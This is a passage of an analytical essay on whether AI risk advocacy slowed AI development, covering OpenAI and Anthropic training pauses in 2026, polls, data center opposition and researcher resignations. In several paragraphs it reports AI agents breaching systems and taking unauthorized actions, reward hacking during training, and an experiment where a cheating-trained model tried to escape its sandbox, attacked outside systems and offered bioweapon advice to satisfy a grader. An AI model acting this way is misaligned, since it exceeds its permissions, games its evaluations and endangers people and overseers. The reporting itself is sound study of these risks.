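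The two-week pause and the suspended run are harder to explain this way. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Altman said that no single decisive event had caused the slowdown. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), a Chinese business news report, reports that he attributed it to an accumulation of research findings, as models improved faster than expected and showed varying degrees of misalignment. Astra, the model that worried OpenAI most, was not involved in the breach.

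OpenAI had an interest in attributing the pause to its own research, because a company looks more responsible if it stops for that reason than if it stops because it has been caught out. The breach was also embarrassing, since researchers took about a week to notice it. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have detected what the system was trying to do, but had underestimated the system and not used them. The breach must have made the research findings more persuasive to anyone at OpenAI who still preferred to keep going.

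Still, a security problem alone would not obviously lead a company to suspend its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, since better security would keep a model from escaping whatever its goals. OpenAI waited for evidence about how the model would behave, which makes sense mainly for people who think that a more capable model with the wrong goals could be dangerous even under good security.

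By mid-August, according to Axios, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, yet only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training. If incidents were enough to force a pause, more companies would likely have paused. The comparison is imperfect, because some incidents were worse than others and a company can pause in secret. But it suggests that the response depended partly on who ran the company and what they already believed about AI.

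Anthropic's postponed pretraining is the hardest case to explain by incidents alone, because Amodei said that an incident was not the cause. He may have meant only that nothing *new* had gone wrong. In August, Anthropic had written that the July incidents made better security even more urgent than it had thought, and better security was one of the two main purposes of the November delay. The incidents probably influenced the decision, but they didn't force it, since Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August and could have started pretraining on schedule.

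### What the warnings contributed

Years of risk advocacy had given the companies rules about when to stop. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra had reached the "critical" level at which its safety framework required a halt, and paused. This is close to what the people who proposed such frameworks had hoped for. Without the framework, OpenAI would still have known that Astra was good at hacking but would have had no agreed point at which to stop.

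Anthropic's record makes the written rules look less important. In February it deleted its promise to pause, which might have forced it to delay training. Its leaders were still willing to delay without that rule, and the company paused some of its training that summer and postponed a much larger run in November. In Anthropic's case, the warnings seem to have worked mainly through the beliefs of its leaders and staff.

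Amodei says he joined the field in 2014 hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and that by 2016 he was working on its risks. A paper he co-wrote that year discussed reward hacking, the same problem that made Anthropic lose three days of training ten years later. Without that research, engineers might not have treated a model's cheating as a sign of something more dangerous. They would surely still have noticed it and wanted to fix it, since a model that cheats is also a worse product.

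Anthropic has since tested that connection. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated emergencies and security tests. The model tried to break out of its simulated environment, attacked simulated outside systems, and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment supports Anthropic's decision to discard bad training, though it came after that decision.

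The warnings also produced investigators outside the companies. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that grew out of the community worried about AI risk. In October they reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Redwood concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had been seeking a high score, not following a longer-term plan. An ordinary security firm could have found the vulnerabilities but would have been less likely to ask about a model's motives.

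Risk advocacy probably contributed little to the emergency shutdowns after the breach or to the 11-day pause, which most companies would have needed anyway. It accounts for more, perhaps around half, of OpenAI's two-week pause and the suspension of its largest run. It probably accounts for most of Anthropic's six-week delay, because a company without fears about powerful AI would have had little reason to wait. These rough judgments assume that the companies were truthful about their reasons.

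### Money and politics

Those explanations are open to doubt. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to appear more attuned to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. A brief pause might be good advertising, since a company that wants to sell AI to banks and hospitals benefits from a reputation for caution. Investors did not react badly to Anthropic's November 30 announcement.

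The timing does not fit this explanation especially well. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the announcement could not have helped sell the $81 billion of stock in the initial offering. The August pauses did come before the offering, but the way Anthropic handled its own pause seems poorly suited to advertising. It first implied that it did not need to pause, then disclosed its pause in a long technical post that also admitted to faulty training tasks and mistakes by its reviewers.

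The pauses may slow AI development less than they appear to. A LessWrong commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. If so, most of the company's chips would stay busy and the "delay" would partly be its normal schedule. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a fake pause. That offers some protection against a fake, but an employee might not know what the schedule would otherwise have been.

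Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Gizmodo was suspicious of this wording, which it thought let companies appear as champions of safety without taking much initiative. The criticism applies better to the endorsements than to the pauses, because stopping some training tasks for several weeks does set a company back in a close race, even if only slightly.

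Politics may have mattered more to OpenAI. The White House had asked it in June to limit GPT-5.6, so by August it had good reason to show that it could restrain itself. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration about Astra. Companies generally prefer a pause they design and can end themselves to one the government designs. No one has produced evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but it is compatible with everything the company did.

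David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, challenged the companies from the opposite direction. In an exchange on X in August, he wrote that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that America would handicap itself against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Earlier in the exchange, Amodei had written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered their promised benefits, and that critics should focus on this rather than "messaging and marketing" (both quoted in Fortune, 2026).

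Amodei's reply gives some support to Andreessen's argument that delay postpones AI's benefits. Sacks's complaint about queues applies to compulsory approval, but the pauses of 2026 were voluntary. His point about China applies to both compulsory approval and voluntary pauses. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up at least a tenth of the lead if Chinese developers kept going. In November he answered that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) found this argument convincing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

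If the companies did pause for commercial or political reasons, risk advocacy could still have caused part of the delay. Customers value a company's reputation for caution only if they think AI is dangerous, and a government asks for restraint only if somebody has persuaded it that restraint is necessary. But the incidents alone persuaded many people, so advocates can't take credit for all of that pressure.

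### Critics who want a longer delay

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, thinks the companies' steps fall far short of what the danger requires. Its criticism is about whether the pauses make AI safe enough, not whether they slowed it down. A six-week delay could be the clearest success risk advocates have had with an AI company and still be much too short to solve the problems they worry about.

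Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has a more basic objection, which would remain even if Anthropic kept every promise it made in November. Amodei's "race to the top", his plan to get competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices, works better when Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think they justify the acceleration.

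It was also unclear how much OpenAI's pause had changed. Altman implied that it might not affect Astra's release, according to the newsletter mtslive. Yet Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said in August that the company was still far from back to normal. OpenAI executives would not estimate how long the new safeguards would delay their work. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI kept its next product on schedule and delayed longer-term research.

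Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent another incident. Outside evaluators have begun working at Anthropic. If their access is as broad as Amodei promised, they should be able to see whether the company holds off pretraining until January and how it uses its chips in the meantime.

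## Public wariness and opposition to data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own pauses in 2026 and could end them when they liked. The public has no control over training runs, but people can refuse to use AI, vote for politicians who want to restrict it, or keep data centers (the warehouses of chips on which companies train and run AI) out of their towns. Risk advocacy slowed AI development in these ways only if its warnings changed people's opinions and those opinions then delayed something developers needed.

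### Polls before and after 2023

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said so in a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Only 8% of adults thought AI was moving too slowly. The poll followed the summer's hacking incidents and the industry's calls for pacing, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found almost the same share, 63%, in February. The two polls offered different answer choices, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the louder warnings changed many people's minds.

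A series that starts before 2023 is more useful, and the best one is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The polling firm YouGov (2023) began asking in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | Very or somewhat concerned about human extinction (YouGov) |
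|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% around the start of December |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June |
| 2026 | 52% | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives in September |

Nearly all of the rise in general concern came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in those months, but so did GPT-4. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT increased worry about extinction by attracting interest and investment. The overall figure has barely changed in three years, so whatever raised concern in 2023 had stopped raising it by that summer.

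The YouGov series should show the influence of risk advocacy more clearly because its questions are about extinction itself. YouGov conducted the first poll, of 20,810 adults, within two weeks of the pause letter's date, and 46% were concerned about AI causing extinction. Concern then fell by ten points as the letter faded from the news. The letter seems to have raised concern temporarily, but without an earlier poll nobody can tell how much of the 46% it caused. Even that April, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

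Concern about extinction has since recovered, but mostly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives fell from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard much the same warnings, but liberals may have found them more convincing, or they may have soured on AI because Trump and the technology companies were promoting it together. Both explanations are probably partly right.

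In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (cited in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The question asked whether future systems could "potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to agree with than YouGov's wording, so the gap between this result and YouGov's lower one does not measure a trend. Warnings about AI can also prompt the polls themselves, as a week of them did for YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

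### What a warning does to its readers

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of ChatGPT, because researchers decide who reads the warning. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike.

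The warnings had a small effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10. The difference there was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause the immediate harms than a catastrophe.

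Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Their results also give a rough idea of how much effect a single exposure to warnings can have. Participants answered right after reading, when the effect was probably near its peak. But real warnings are repeated, and some come from a Nobel laureate or the head of an AI company, so years of them might well have a larger effect than five headlines on a survey site.

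Changing how people rate a danger is easier than getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested which messages would make people more likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

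This method only ranks messages against one another, so the extinction messages may still have persuaded some people. But search data also suggest that the public had little interest in extinction risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

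Trippenbach and his colleagues worry about catastrophe, but they advise others who share that worry to campaign on jobs and children instead, in the hope of winning rules that also reduce the larger danger. If advocates follow that advice, their influence will become even harder to measure, because a poll would record a voter as worried about jobs even if someone afraid of extinction had persuaded them.

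### Jobs, crime and experience

People who dislike AI usually give more ordinary reasons than the risk of extinction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in rural Minnesota said he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Adults under 30 are the only age group whose general concern about AI has kept rising since 2023, from 42% to 55%. The share of them who expect job losses rose especially fast, from 61% to 73% in two years.

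Workers are less worried about their own jobs, but that worry has grown too. In March, 30% of them were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in May 2023 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Americans also worry about crime and abuse. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, as saying of its September poll that Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about AI threatening humanity.

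Fear of job losses cannot fully explain the growing concern about AI. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm society rose from 40% to 47%, and concern about extinction rose by six points. Yet YouGov (2025) found that fewer people than before expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. Warnings about AI risk may account for some of the change, since *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that could end with AI wiping out humanity, came out that April.

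Experience with AI is another possible cause. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed in 2026. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) says the fear is concentrated in wealthy countries with many daily users. People there have seen more of AI's faults, but they have probably also read more about its dangers, and either could explain their fear. The same ambiguity affects a late 2024 YouGov poll, cited by MarketingProfs, in which 36% of all respondents were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

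The warnings therefore probably explain much of the concern Americans express when asked about extinction, since few people would have thought of it on their own. They explain much less of the general unease, which can easily come from people's jobs, their children's phones and the news.

### Projects that opponents stopped

Public resistance has been strongest against data centers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opponents helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It then counted $98 billion blocked or delayed in about three months in spring 2025. The energy news outlet Heatmap found that at least 25 projects were canceled after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as the year before. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, nearly half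 of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners originally planned for Stargate, their network of data centers.

The dollar figures overstate the effect. They include the full price of a project even if opponents delayed it by only a few months. Developers also propose more data centers than they expect to build, often proposing the same project in several places, so some of the canceled projects would never have opened anyway.

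A developer can also continue with a project after a city rejects it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a $3.6 billion complex called Project Blue after residents objected to the water and electricity it would need. The developer switched to a cooling system that used far less water and kept pursuing the site outside the city's control. That same month, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center proposals for a year. This was one of the first of many local moratoriums, which still leave developers free to look for land in other towns.

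By November 2026 the issue had reached state politics. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centers went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building data centers, unseated Governor Greg Abbott. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the call for a moratorium and won reelection. The ballot measures are good evidence of hostility to data centers. The two governors' races are weaker evidence, because Democrats did well across the country and voters had many other reasons for their choices.

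In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would halt construction nationally, so developers could not avoid it by building elsewhere in the country, as they can with local moratoriums. The bill has not passed. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"*, an appeal from a letter-writing group, asks for a pause "until we know more about these data centers" and refers members to reports on the centers' environmental impact and local unpopularity. It does not mention extinction. Sanders does worry about losing control of AI, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

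### Whether voters want AI itself paused

David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal and founded a nonprofit that warns the public about it, thinks opposition to data centers is about more than power bills. In an article on the midterms, he argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He cites polls in which Americans of all parties favor a pause, and most would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts, even with competition from China.

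He could still be right even though the ballot measures were about data centers rather than AI. Voters who wanted to stop AI had no measure that would do so, and could reasonably have treated a vote against a data center as the next best option. People who want a pause would then have voted the same way as people who want a quiet street.

A Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* helps distinguish opposition to AI from concern about a data center's local effects. In the poll, 37% of respondents supported a new data center nearby and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. People who would accept a data center at no added cost but not for $5 a month are not trying to stop AI. When respondents named their biggest concern, 29% chose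 higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts, and 21% chose job losses.

The complaints that Data Center Watch recorded from local groups were likewise about utility bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of open land. A company can address most of these. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise their neighbors' bills, but no such promise could address the fear that its AI might kill everybody.

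Krueger's polls also measure what people agree to when asked, not what they vote on. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine-tenths of those who thought extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI off their list. The incidents of the summer may have changed some of their minds before November.

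Krueger is probably right that a majority would accept a pause, but there is little evidence that this is why they opposed data centers. He also does not think a construction moratorium would be enough. He proposes to stop making chips that can train AI and to build chips that can only run approved models, which town councils could not do.

### Waiting for power and chips

Data centers are often delayed by a lack of available power rather than by public opposition. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, the utility Dominion Energy said in 2024 that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that strain on electricity grids could delay about a fifth of the data centers planned worldwide by 2030. That November, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said his problem was no longer a shortage of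 chips but of places with enough power to plug them in.

Chip problems also cause delays. In 2024, a design flaw in Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of AI chips, reportedly set back large shipments by about three months. Nearly every leading developer was waiting for those chips, so the delay affected more companies at once than any local campaign against a data center has.

The wait for electricity also overlaps with the delays that opponents cause. If residents hold up a building permit for a year while the developer is waiting three years for electricity, they have not delayed the data center. And where the grid can supply only so many new customers, canceling one project may let another connect sooner. But local groups also fight power lines and gas plants, so they are responsible for part of the wait for electricity. Even so, opponents have probably caused much less delay than the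 shortage of power.

### Use and spending

More than a billion people now use AI despite public wariness. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) cites Pew figures showing that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. About one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of people who never used AI in their everyday lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, while daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%. In Britain, half of the public uses AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

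AI use might have grown faster if people trusted AI more. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to a 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University reported by Semafor, and a hospital or bank might adopt AI slowly for fear of upsetting its customers. But the survey does not measure how many customers stayed away because of distrust. Many critics also use AI. Adults under 30 are now about as concerned as older adults, and most of them use chatbots.

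Investors do not seem to have held back either. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year, about 60% more than in 2025, mostly on data centers and their equipment. Anthropic's huge share offering came weeks after the votes against data centers. Local opposition may raise the price of land and power, but companies spending on this scale can usually pay more or build elsewhere.

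### How much of the credit belongs to risk advocacy

Risk advocacy probably deserves about a tenth of the credit for the data centers that opponents blocked or delayed. This is a guess, but a much larger share would be hard to defend, because the opponents' stated objections are mostly local, warnings of catastrophe have small effects in experiments, and few of the people who expect extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. Zero would be too low, because warnings have made it respectable to see the whole industry as dangerous, and residents who already distrust AI companies are easier to recruit against a new data center.

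Advocates can claim more of the credit for the bills in Congress, especially the one to ban superintelligence, but those bills have not delayed anything. Even the full effect of local opposition on frontier AI has probably been small so far, because companies could often move a blocked project or were waiting for power anyway.

Risk advocacy may eventually gain more from the data center fights than it contributed to them. Anger over electricity bills gave politicians a reason to oppose AI companies, and some now want much more than cheaper power. According to Krueger, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said after the election that a pause on advanced AI development should top the Democrats' agenda on their first day in control.

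## Researchers who refuse or leave capabilities work

Unlike the public, researchers can withhold their labor from AI companies. Some turn down capabilities jobs, resign from them, or move to safety work at the same company. Others keep quiet about discoveries that might help someone build a stronger model. Most of these people never announced what they did, so it is hard to weigh their lost work against the talent that warnings about AI risk drew into the field.

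### Jobs declined

Risk advocates have been asking people for years to stay out of capabilities work. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked the people doing it to stop. Mowshowitz rated direct capabilities work "maximally bad" and warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up doing it anyway. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, quotes both men and argues that their advice does more harm than good. (The "timelines" in the title are estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive.)

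There is no good count of the people who followed this advice, because people who never apply for a job leave no record and those who reject an offer seldom publish the reason. The essay mentions young people who skip a doctorate in AI for fear of speeding up AI development, but it doesn't name any.

Surveys of researchers have measured their beliefs about AI risk, not how many have turned down work because of it. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The survey would also have missed anyone who had avoided the field altogether.

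Some refusals only move talent from one frontier company to another, so the frontier loses very little. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin thinks they are wrong and wants them to stop. He doesn't explain how he arrived at "dozens", but the pattern fits Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract recruits to Anthropic.

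### What one refusal is worth

Even a person who leaves AI entirely slows it by less than their own output, because the company hires someone else. The loss is the difference between the two:

**effect = people lost × output of each × (1 − share replaced)**

The share replaced is the fraction of the lost output that the company recovers from whoever does the work instead. It is probably high for an ordinary engineer at a famous company. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer produces one unit of work a year and the next candidate is 95% as good. The company then loses 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05 units, or less than three weeks of one engineer's work.

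If a rare specialist produces as much as ten ordinary engineers and the company can recover only half of that output, the effect of the specialist's refusal is 1 × 10 × (1 − 0.5), or 5 units. In this invented example, one specialist's refusal has the same effect as the refusals of a hundred engineers. The result is very sensitive to the share replaced. If an engineer's replacement were 90% as good instead of 95%, the effect of the refusal would double.

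Nobody has measured how much an AI company slows down when researchers leave. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, guesses that the last people a leading company hires are only somewhat worse than the rest, which would make most individuals fairly easy to replace. He also guesses that growth in computing power has done more than growth in staff to improve AI companies' methods. If he is right on both points, a company that lost 1% of its researchers would slow down by less than 1%.

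Greenblatt also guesses that having worse employees holds Meta back substantially, so talent does matter when a whole company has less of it. A few scattered refusals would not cause that. A company might fall behind if most of the best researchers avoided it, although its rivals would then have those researchers.

### Resignations

Most of the famous resignations took few or no workers away from capabilities research. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI and later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He was 75 when he left, and Google had many younger people to build its next models, but his departure mattered because his reputation gave the warning weight.

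Steven Adler left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years. He announced his departure in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". But Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, describes him as a leader of safety research, so his departure took safety work away from OpenAI and left its capabilities teams intact.

Several other researchers who left AI companies had also been working on safety. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever were leading OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI when they left in May 2024. Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another AI company. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, during what *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described as a week of departures by safety researchers from leading companies.

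The closest thing to a count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He said in August 2024 that nearly half of its staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had also lost its heads of ethics and safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Their reasons are not public, so it would be wrong to count all four departures as protests. If these departures affected OpenAI's speed at all, they may have increased it, because fewer people remained to object.

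Jacob Coxon was an exception because he did capabilities work. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving AI and that neither was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first.

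Experienced pretraining researchers are harder to replace than most engineers, so Anthropic may have lost more than a few weeks of work. Still, one departure is unlikely to have noticeably slowed a company of its size. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's roughly 1 million, although all three had much the same message.

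Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year. He points out that attention can attract more attention, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Support from senior colleagues probably also made people more willing to listen. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

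Hubinger and Marks did not resign. Their replies show that fearing AI is only weakly connected to refusing to work for a company that builds it, even among people who rate the danger as high as Coxon did. Marks said that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Politicians responded quickly to Coxon's resignation. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A resignation, apparently Coxon's, also reportedly motivated the Senate's bipartisan safety bill, but talks on the bill had stalled by the end of the month.

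It is harder to show that Coxon slowed any company down. Two days before his announcement, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei first called for a slowdown within a week of Coxon's posts, so the posts may have affected when he published. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he became convinced over several months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

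Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that the executives' statements added to the surge of attention, so even the publicity was not entirely due to Coxon. OpenAI had begun on August 28 to train a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and it is not known to have stopped because of him. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the United States, "We can't pause."

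### Transfers to safety work

A company can also move its own staff off capabilities work. After its models broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The company also gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security goals, apparently before it could return to its usual work.

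A transfer has an advantage over a resignation in the formula because a company that moves people on purpose has no reason to replace them right away. If Anthropic left all 150 posts empty, the share replaced was zero. But product engineers mostly build features for customers, and delaying those does little to slow the next frontier model. The pretraining researchers matter much more, and Anthropic has not said how many of them it reassigned or for how long.

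Anthropic moved more researchers that autumn, according to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, who reads Amodei's November essay as saying that a significant number went from capabilities to alignment and safety. Anthropic was also postponing its next pretraining run, so some of these researchers may have had less capabilities work to do anyway. Counting both the postponement and the transfers in full could therefore count part of the delay twice.

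As with the pauses, risk advocacy probably contributed more to the November transfers, which no new incident had forced, than to the summer ones.

### Results kept secret

In 2018, Yudkowsky's institute announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because publication would improve safety. Conjecture, a start-up whose chief executive later signed the pause letter, adopted rules in 2022 that sorted its projects by how widely staff could discuss them. Anthropic, which has far more capabilities research to withhold, wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish this work because it does not want to speed up progress.

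Some researchers apply the same caution to safety work. Interpretability research, for example, studies what happens inside a model, and its findings could also help engineers build a better one. Soares has encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier.

Outsiders can't tell how much delay this secrecy has caused, because the results are secret. The institute's secrecy probably caused very little. Soares wrote in 2020 that the research behind the 2018 policy had largely failed, so a capabilities team may not have found much to use. Anthropic's secrecy could matter more, because its methods demonstrably work. But Anthropic still uses those methods itself, so its secrecy slows only its competitors. Any company might keep such secrets from a rival. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe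 GPT-4's design. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish papers that might help competitors.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that this kind of caution also harms safety research. Researchers who keep results from one another cannot build on each other's work or find each other's mistakes, and those who avoid any topic that might help capabilities may avoid the most promising ones. The essay argues that anyone who learns how to make a general intelligence safe will have to learn something about how to make one. It also warns that the companies building advanced AI will never use safety research that its discoverers hide from them.

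The institute's own experience gives this complaint some support. The essay quotes someone from the institute who thought it had been "overly cautious". Its researchers had avoided discussing their work even with other alignment researchers, in case a useful way of thinking spread to OpenAI. The speaker concluded that they had too little evidence for that fear and should have shared more.

A reply to the essay defends a narrower kind of secrecy. If an idea is important and correct, the people building advanced AI will eventually find it, so a researcher can keep quiet until they do and then discuss it openly. This seems sensible for an idea that mainly helps capabilities, but the delay lasts only until somebody else has the idea. If the idea is also useful for safety, other safety researchers are delayed just as long. The reply therefore recommends deciding case by case, which its writer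 admits is stressful and leaves him unsure whether he has decided correctly.

### Safety-minded people who join

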